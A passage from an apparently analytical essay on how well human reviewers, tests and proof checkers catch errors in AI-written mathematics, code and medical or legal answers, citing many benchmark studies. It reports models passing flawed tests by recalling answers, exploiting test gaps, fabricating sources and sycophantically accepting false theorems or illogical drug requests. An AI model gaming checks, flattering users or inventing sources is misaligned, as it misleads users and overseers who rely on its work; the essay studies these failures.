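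Referees sometimes disagreed, usually about how much repair a proof needed. In one pair, one referee judged the proof "essentially flawless" and the other judged that it needed "minor revisions". In the matroid case, the referees debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions, and spent a lot of time trying to fill the gap. They thought the missing claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. For another flawed proof, one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix everything.

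Nobody planted errors in these proofs, so the test can't show how many flaws went unnoticed by every referee. Conditions for checking were also unusually good. Referees could compare the proofs with human solutions, each proof was at most 12 pages, and two or three specialists read each one. Thirty referees met for two days, so if all of them worked both days, marking took about a day and a half of expert time per proof.

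### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean can replace much of this reading. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a precise programming language, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or theorems already checked. If a theorem applies only to positive numbers, the proof must show that the number in question is positive, and cannot just say that this is easy to see. Lean would have rejected the proof about stochastic equations at the point where it needed a result to hold everywhere. It would also reject a "proof" of a false theorem that a model had written to please a user.

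If a proof passes the check, its formal statement follows from the axioms, assuming the core program has no bug and the author has not added an axiom. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A faulty definition can do more damage, because if no object satisfies it, any claim about all such objects is automatically true and easy to prove. The invented definition in the von Neumann algebra proof shows that models do make mistakes of this general kind, and Lean would accept a valid argument from a wrong definition.

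A model may also write the formal statements. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, assembled 68 conjectures for a benchmark that uses Lean. Fifty already had formal statements from a Google project, and Epoch used AI to write the other 18. Epoch said those 18 were fairly simple and had passed its first review, but that its staff were not Lean experts and errors might remain.

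Because Lean checks the proof, people need to check only the statement and its definitions. This saves a great deal of work when a conjecture fits on one line and its proof runs to hundreds of pages, because oversight can then stay strong even if nobody understands the proof. It saves less work in fields where stating a theorem takes pages of definitions.

Writing formal proofs used to be much harder for models than writing ordinary ones. In a 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a set of university competition problems, while the best specialized Lean model solved less than 19% of the full benchmark. A private system with a more elaborate search reached 50%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and said its model had spent about 88 hours on the solution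 and 17 on formalizing and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, divided into 372 groups of related results and produced largely by an unreleased model. They include claimed advances on some of the best-known problems in mathematics, such as a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

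OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. It also revised 14 more manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. In late November, Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals.

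The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the three withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs. That fits the idea that automatic checking keeps errors out, but one sign error caused all three withdrawals, so they amount to a single case. Counting how many of the 14 revised papers had Lean proofs would be more informative, though some of those revisions concerned hypotheses and citations, and Lean can't check whether a citation is right.

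The three withdrawals out of 722 also can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because they reflect only the errors people have found so far. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per proof, refereeing all the manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Refereeing would probably take longer than that, since these problems have no human solutions to compare with and the papers may be longer. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

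Some experts could not read the papers well enough to look for errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Her account doesn't establish whether this was correct, and a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which model is right.

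How OpenAI chose the manuscripts also matters. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to Mowshowitz, the prompt told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open, which does little to encourage the model to report that it failed.

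Selecting successes from many attempts makes a small false-approval rate more serious. For illustration, if a model wrote a confident proof for each of 4,000 problems and 400 of the proofs were sound, a checker that approved every sound proof and only 5% of the others would pass 400 good proofs and 180 bad ones, so 31% of the published results would be wrong. The real share could be far lower, particularly if the model admitted failure on most problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, and knowing how it failed would help to estimate the real share. Results with a working Lean proof largely avoid this problem, provided the formal statements are right.

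People disagree about how far to trust even proofs verified in Lean. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University questions whether the Lean verification of the Navier–Stokes result is reliable, and therefore whether the verifications of the hundreds of new results are. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia.

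A paper can also contain correct proofs and still misrepresent what is new. OpenAI had published ten other results in August, and its model wrote formal versions of those too. But Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper concluded that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least ten years. In First Proof's October test, referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

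### When the answer key is wrong

Checking final answers can also fail, because people have to supply the correct answers and sometimes get them wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and other experts reviewed. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had experts review a random sample again and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

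That estimate was much too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A tally on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

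If the two figures count the same kinds of fault, the second expert reviewers found only about one in eight of the faults. The comparison is rough, since the later review may have counted smaller faults, but it suggests that specialists can approve a wrong solution even when they have time and are asked to look for mistakes. It also shows that AI can help people find errors they have missed, at least when they confirm the results themselves.

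Models' scores rose on the corrected problems while their ranking stayed similar, according to Digital Applied (2026). This suggests that the old key had often marked correct answers wrong. The same mistakes in a key used for RLVR would probably do less harm than raters who approve convincing errors. A model would earn a reward for a wrong answer only if it matched the wrong answer in the key, and sounding confident wouldn't help. The model would still lose rewards for some correct answers, and a developer who looked only at its score would underestimate its mathematical ability.

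## Large codebases: what tests and reviewers let through

Weak oversight can still matter in code, even though programmers have used automatic checks for decades, because people have to read the code to judge whatever the tests don't cover. In most large projects, a developer proposes a change as a pull request and a reviewer reads it. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the main code.

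SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, replaces that decision with tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem. The other set, called regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, to show that nothing else broke. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

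Even correct tests leave a lot unchecked. A function with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, and a test suite may try a dozen. A login form can pass every test with ordinary usernames and still let an attacker in with a specially written one. Ordinary tests also wouldn't reveal that a change duplicates code from elsewhere in the project, or that its design will make the next feature harder to add.

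### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human judgment in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. These tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the tests written by the original human author. METR staff read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

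| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four passing attempts are too few for precise percentages. Still, apart from problems with core functionality, the code that passed had about as many problems as the code that failed, so passing the tests was little evidence of quality in other respects. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. The staff who judged the code weren't maintainers of these projects, and both projects have strict standards that much everyday software doesn't need to meet.

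A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 pull requests that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, without being told which changes came from people. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

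Maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so their judgments are clearly noisy. Part of the reason may be that they lacked their usual automatic tools and were reviewing old problems. They still rated about 85% of all the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready. With only 47 of these changes, the true baseline acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. METR would adjust a raw acceptance rate of 34% to 50%, but the correct adjusted figure could be anywhere from 43% to 62%.

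The maintainers rejected changes that didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were badly written. Better tests could catch the first two faults but not the third, and the models differed more in code quality than their test scores suggested. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially worse than the Claude models'. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where two models gave similar numbers of correct final answers but different numbers of valid proofs.

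These results fit the idea that models are weaker where nothing checks them automatically, but they don't show that training caused the weakness. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. Maintainers could see the faults, so the results are evidence about the limits of tests, not about errors that experts can't see. Newer models may do better, since most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

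### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

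These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that correctly fixed every problem as described might therefore score no more than about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. However, some models passed flawed tests because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it named a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention, and recalled roughly which software version had introduced it.

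OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that reject correct code than tests that accept bad code. METR's maintainers mostly read code that had passed, so they mainly found bad code that the tests had accepted. Neither study gives a complete error rate for the benchmark. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, but flawed problems still passed review, much as they did in FrontierMath.

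OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. In one review, AI agents led the work and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks. In another, five engineers examined each task that an automatic filter had flagged, which identified 249.

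The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or about 587. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete work through, but the agents put only about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in that category, and it was the engineers' most common label for about 69 (9.4%). Models therefore probably also passed some tasks by guessing or remembering requirements that the descriptions left out.

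If developers build training tasks in the same way, a test that requires an arbitrary function name will deny reward to some correct solutions. In the arithmetic experiments, wrong rejections like this mostly slowed learning. Tests that check only half of a feature will do more harm, because they reward models for building only that half, and models sometimes learn to exploit such gaps deliberately. The engineers marked low coverage as the main problem more than twice as often as the agents' review did, so an automated audit may miss some of the more harmful flaws.

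### Twice as many pull requests and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that wanted its engineers to produce more code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave its engineers AI coding tools with no spending limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

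| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

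One explanation is that quality held up. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, when it should have risen if reviewers were letting more faulty code through. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers opened more pull requests to fix bugs, but pull requests for new features increased by nearly the same amount. Reviewers were also still paying some attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

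The other explanation is that reviewers stopped distinguishing good changes from bad ones. The merge rate can't rule this out. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones. If they also approve half of the faulty ones, they merge 90.5% of all changes. If they can't tell the difference and approve 95% of both, they merge 95%. The merge rate rises only slightly, but the share of all changes that are faulty and merged nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. The company's merge rate fell by six points, which could mean that reviewers became stricter or that developers abandoned more of the code they had generated with little effort.

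Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the code is in use, but someone has to notice a fault first. Developers with AI may also find it easier to fix a fault than to undo the whole change. He and colleagues estimate that a typical developer's bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may finally have had time for old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had neither the company's bug tracker nor a record of which files each change touched. They also classified pull requests by title, so part of the increase may come from how AI tools write titles.

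Better data could decide between the explanations. The company could trace each bug found over the next year or two to the change that introduced it, and compare the number of bugs per thousand changed lines with the rate before 2025. After accounting for size and risk, the rate should be stable if quality held up and should rise if review stopped working, particularly in code that people approved without comment. A quicker test would be to have independent engineers re-review a random sample of merged and rejected changes. If they found about as many faults in the merged changes as in the rejected ones, the original reviews weren't separating good changes from bad. Damage to maintainability would take longer to show up.

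Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how carefully people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people used AI to help write pull requests, most of those requests were closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. Agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks, and the resulting pull requests would be quicker to merge however carefully people read them.

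The companies building AI are in a similar position. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that code from automated accounts received far fewer still. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. They argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand, and propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help, and that the work stop if they can't.

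### What AI reviewers catch

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes "critic" models that OpenAI trained to help its human raters find problems in model-written code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and people preferred the critics' comments to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

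The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", although most of the tasks didn't involve code. This is rare direct evidence that raters' false approvals reached a commercial model's training data. We can't calculate a false-approval rate from it because we don't know how many "flawless" answers the critics examined.

Current AI reviewers performed very differently on two benchmarks from late 2026. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems found only about a third of 174 known bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of bugs in open-source projects within its five top-ranked comments. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

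Much of the difference probably comes from the models and the choice of bugs. Pereira and colleagues tested older or smaller models, and only on bugs that people had reported after the code was merged. Half of Yang and colleagues' 1,000 open-source tasks used bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, which were easier for the AI reviewers too. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the bugs discovered after merging. Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, and it found 33.7% of the bugs discovered after merging in one study and 33.4% in the other. The bugs and setups differed, so the close match is partly luck, but the two benchmarks disagree less than their headline results suggest.

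AI reviewers do worse on large private codebases than on open-source projects. When Yang and colleagues tested agents on 800 tasks from two huge repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer needs to know how the rest of the system behaves. But this difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. The models may also know less about private code because it wasn't in their training data.

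A code reviewer can make sensible comments and still miss important bugs. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Someone rating its comments one by one would think it was a good reviewer because they wouldn't see what it missed, just as a doctor may approve a treatment plan without noticing that something is missing. Judging whether a comment is useful is also hard. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 48% to 75%.

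*CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, describes a trade-off in which AI reviewers either miss serious faults or give developers too many unhelpful comments. In the second version, having a model criticize and revise its own review improved both detection and usefulness for all four models. Yang and colleagues don't measure false alarms, so their results don't show how many of the roughly six comments Claude Opus 5 made per review would have wasted a developer's time.

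Yang and colleagues find that the best agent could have caught earlier 64.2% of the open-source bugs that were discovered after merging. This is more informative than their calculation that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% doesn't measure how well people review, because the benchmark was built with equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

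People and models seem to notice different things. Human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems, while agents did better on severe bugs and reliability. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, AI comments redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time, even though these differences should make human and AI review useful together.

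AI reviewers also sometimes accepted misleading change descriptions or code comments as accurate. This is a particular risk when a model wrote both the code and the description, because the same misunderstanding can produce both a bug and a confident explanation of why the code is correct.

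## Whether fabrication and sycophancy differ by domain

We cannot rank medicine, law, mathematics and code by comparing error rates from separate studies, because the questions and scoring differ too much. On LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics, the rate of unsupported claims for GPT-5 models can be as low as about 1% without web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure but reports a rate of 93% for GPT-5 on questions about medical guidelines. Its questions were more obscure and its scoring was stricter. To compare domains, we need studies that test several of them with the same method.

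### Fabrication in four domains

HalluHard has 250 opening questions each on legal cases, published medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. Half the research questions draw on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and one asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

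Models had to cite a source for every factual claim. In the three domains other than coding, the team sampled up to five claims from each answer, and an automatic judge looked up and read the sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support it. True statements with the wrong source also counted, so a rate of 86% in medicine doesn't mean that 86% of the statements were false. In coding, a whole answer counted as hallucinated if it used a package or function that doesn't exist, or invented an argument for a real function.

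| Model | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research papers | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 74.6% |
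| Average of all 15 without search | 55% | 88% | 88% | 50% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because one model's legal rate varied by almost eight points depending on how much it reasoned before answering. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at the low reasoning setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

The coding column isn't directly comparable with the others. Scoring whole answers makes coding look worse, because an answer with five independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being hallucinated, has a 41% chance of containing at least one hallucination. But the coding judge checked mainly for things that don't exist, the equivalent of an invented court case, so a program that calls a real function and does the wrong thing could pass. This makes coding look better, and the two effects may not cancel out.

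Law, medicine and research were scored the same way, and all 15 models without web search did better on legal questions than on medical ones, by 32 points on average. Weak oversight would explain this gap only if raters find errors about medical guidelines much harder to catch than errors about court cases. That isn't obvious, since checking either kind means opening the source and understanding it, and practising lawyers have filed many citations to cases that don't exist. No study described so far measured false approvals in both fields in the same way, so any ranking of the domains by difficulty for raters is partly guesswork.

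Research papers are hard to check. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to judge just over 120 claims from ten answers, or about five minutes per claim. Even so, models did no worse on research papers than on medical guidelines.

Web search gives a better clue to the cause, because it changes what a model can read while it answers but not how raters judged it during training. With search, Opus 4.5's rate on medical guidelines fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, and its rates in all four domains were within four points of each other. For this model, most of the gap between medicine and law seems to come from not being able to read the source while answering. GPT-5.2-thinking still did worse in medicine than in law with search, so lack of access to sources may not be the full explanation.

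The remaining errors are mostly of the kind that a hurried rater would miss. On research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%, but the judge was instructed to count content as unsupported whenever the reference was faulty. Subtracting the first share from the second shows that search hardly changed misgrounding, which was about 46% of claims before search and 45% after. For Opus 4.5, the same subtraction gives a fall from 45% to 23%. Fan and colleagues suggest a cause unrelated to raters, which is that paper titles appear all over the web while the details appear only in the full text. Models also couldn't open many of the PDFs they found.

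Hallucination rates also vary a lot within coding. GPT-5 hallucinated in 62.0% of its answers about Elixir and 28.7% of those about Python, though anyone can look up whether a package exists in either language. Elixir is far less widely used, so models were probably trained on less of it.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science. Hallucination didn't seem to depend on the domain. It depended more on whether the thing asked about was real. Models often declined to answer about invented papers and artworks but guessed about obscure real ones, perhaps because a guess about something real has some chance of being right. With 50 questions in each category, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between domains. It also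 didn't cover law, medicine or code.

### Knowing the answer and knowing when to stop

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recall specialist facts and whether they abstain when they can't. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 short-answer questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined group for science, engineering and mathematics. One legal question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and one software question is which error JavaScript gives for a particular command. Models answer without search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

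A grading model labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers and abstentions. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its index is 10 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If it had abstained on 200 of the questions it got wrong, its index would be 30 and its hallucination rate about 17%, with the same number of correct answers.

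In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, Grok 4 led in health and science, and GPT-5.1 led in business. These results don't show whether models are worse at health than at law, because Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain before publishing them. If every model scored between −50 and −10 in health and between −10 and 30 in law, the best model in each domain would still get the same shade of green. Even the raw scores might not show which domain is harder for models, because the team used models' answers to make sure the questions were hard enough, which could hide real differences in difficulty between fields.

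The differences between developers are easier to see. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The questions were the same, so the models or their settings must make some far more likely to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. Better models don't necessarily abstain more. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% of answers correct and an index of 43. That implies about 24% incorrect answers, or nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% correct and an index of 4.8, so it answered wrongly on about half of the questions it didn't get right. The newer model makes fewer errors overall because it gets more questions right, but on the rest it is more likely than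 the older model to give a wrong answer.

These benchmarks measure calibration only roughly. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 arithmetic answers and 100 answers about drug doses, and gets 90 of the arithmetic answers and 60 of the dose answers right. It is well calibrated in arithmetic and overconfident by 30 percentage points on doses. If it had stated 60% confidence on the doses, it would have made just as many mistakes, but a nurse reading its answers would know to look them up. If raters reward confidence in fields where they can't check the answers, models should be more overconfident in those fields, even after allowing for how hard the questions are.

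Neither Fan and colleagues nor Artificial Analysis asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and an attempted answer on AA-Omniscience doesn't show how confident the model was. The index rewards answering whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, but the instructions don't include this rule, so two equally confident models could differ in whether they answer. Neither set of results therefore shows whether models from 2025 and 2026 are more overconfident about medicine than about code.

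### Sycophancy in mathematics and medicine

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that are now old, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on mathematics problems and requests for medical advice. After a model answered, a scripted user objected, and a judge checked whether the answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In another version, the objection came before the model answered. Objections came in four strengths, from simple disagreement to a fake citation.

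Fanous and colleagues found that models changed their answers to match the user in 58% of cases. This figure includes both progressive changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, and regressive changes, from a right answer to a wrong one. Regressive changes, the only kind that reduce accuracy, made up 3.5% to 8.1% of cases in mathematics. The paper gives no separate figure for medicine, but its totals imply roughly 27%.

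This gap fits the weak-oversight hypothesis, since verifiers can check only the mathematics answers, but equal sycophancy in both subjects could also produce a gap this large. The percentages are shares of all answers, and a model can abandon a right answer only if it gave one first. As an invented example, suppose a model gives in to 30% of objections to its correct answers in both subjects. If 20% of its first answers are correct in mathematics and 90% in medicine, regressive changes will make up 6% of cases in mathematics and 27% in medicine.

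The medical answers are also harder to mark. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which applies SycEval's method to a different set of mathematics problems, compares each mathematics answer with a single number and each medical answer with up to 600 characters of reference text. A judge could easily mark two similar medical answers differently. SycEval's objection also includes a request for a concise reply. Brevity wouldn't affect the marking of a number, but a shorter medical answer could lose marks for leaving something out even if the model hadn't changed its conclusion.

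The wording of an objection can matter even more. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that SycEval's weaker objections suggested a specific answer only when they came before the model's reply. When the team added a suggested answer to the objections that came after the reply, small open models followed the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. SycEval had reported that early objections caused more sycophancy, but with the wording matched, the result reversed in three of five tests. The templates were the same for both subjects, so this flaw doesn't by itself explain a gap between them. But naming a wrong number may not put the same pressure on a model as naming a wrong treatment, and a method this sensitive to wording can't support fine comparisons.

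In its multi-turn trials, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) keeps only cases where the model's first answer was correct, so it measures the share of correct answers that a model gives up. All 1.2 million of the study's trials are medical. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests whether models accept correct suggestions as well as whether they resist wrong ones, because a test of resistance alone would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its mind.

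### False theorems, illogical requests and discharge notes

*BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove false theorems and counts a model as sycophantic if it accepts the false statement. Sycophancy was widespread among the ten models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So models can be sycophantic in mathematics too, even though it has verifiers. This may be because the verifiers mostly check final answers, and a model trained only on true theorems and solvable problems is never trained to reject false statements.

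Models with better problem-solving scores tended to be less sycophantic (correlation −0.62), but because only ten models were tested, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 was highly sycophantic despite having the third-best problem-solving score.

Models also go along with premises they could recognize as false. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests that treated equivalent drugs as though they were different. For example, a request might ask for a notice telling patients to replace a brand-name drug with its generic version because the brand is unsafe, when both contain the same ingredient. The models had the knowledge to detect the mistake, but they complied with up to 100% of requests. Telling them that they could refuse and prompting them to recall the facts first helped considerably,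 as did further training on examples of illogical requests. With these changes, models refused nearly all such requests.

Raters' ignorance probably can't explain this behavior, because a rater could check each case in seconds with a pharmacist or a drug list. The behavior looks more like a general habit of doing what the user asks, which may come from training on ratings but doesn't have to depend on raters missing errors. Chen and colleagues tested only medical requests, so their results can't show whether the habit is worse in medicine than in other domains.

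False claims in a document can also mislead models. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues put false medical claims into hospital discharge notes and social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the discharge notes misled models more often. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall and almost 47% of those in discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* puts the study's size at nine models and over a million prompts, but Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* puts it at 20 models and over three million queries.

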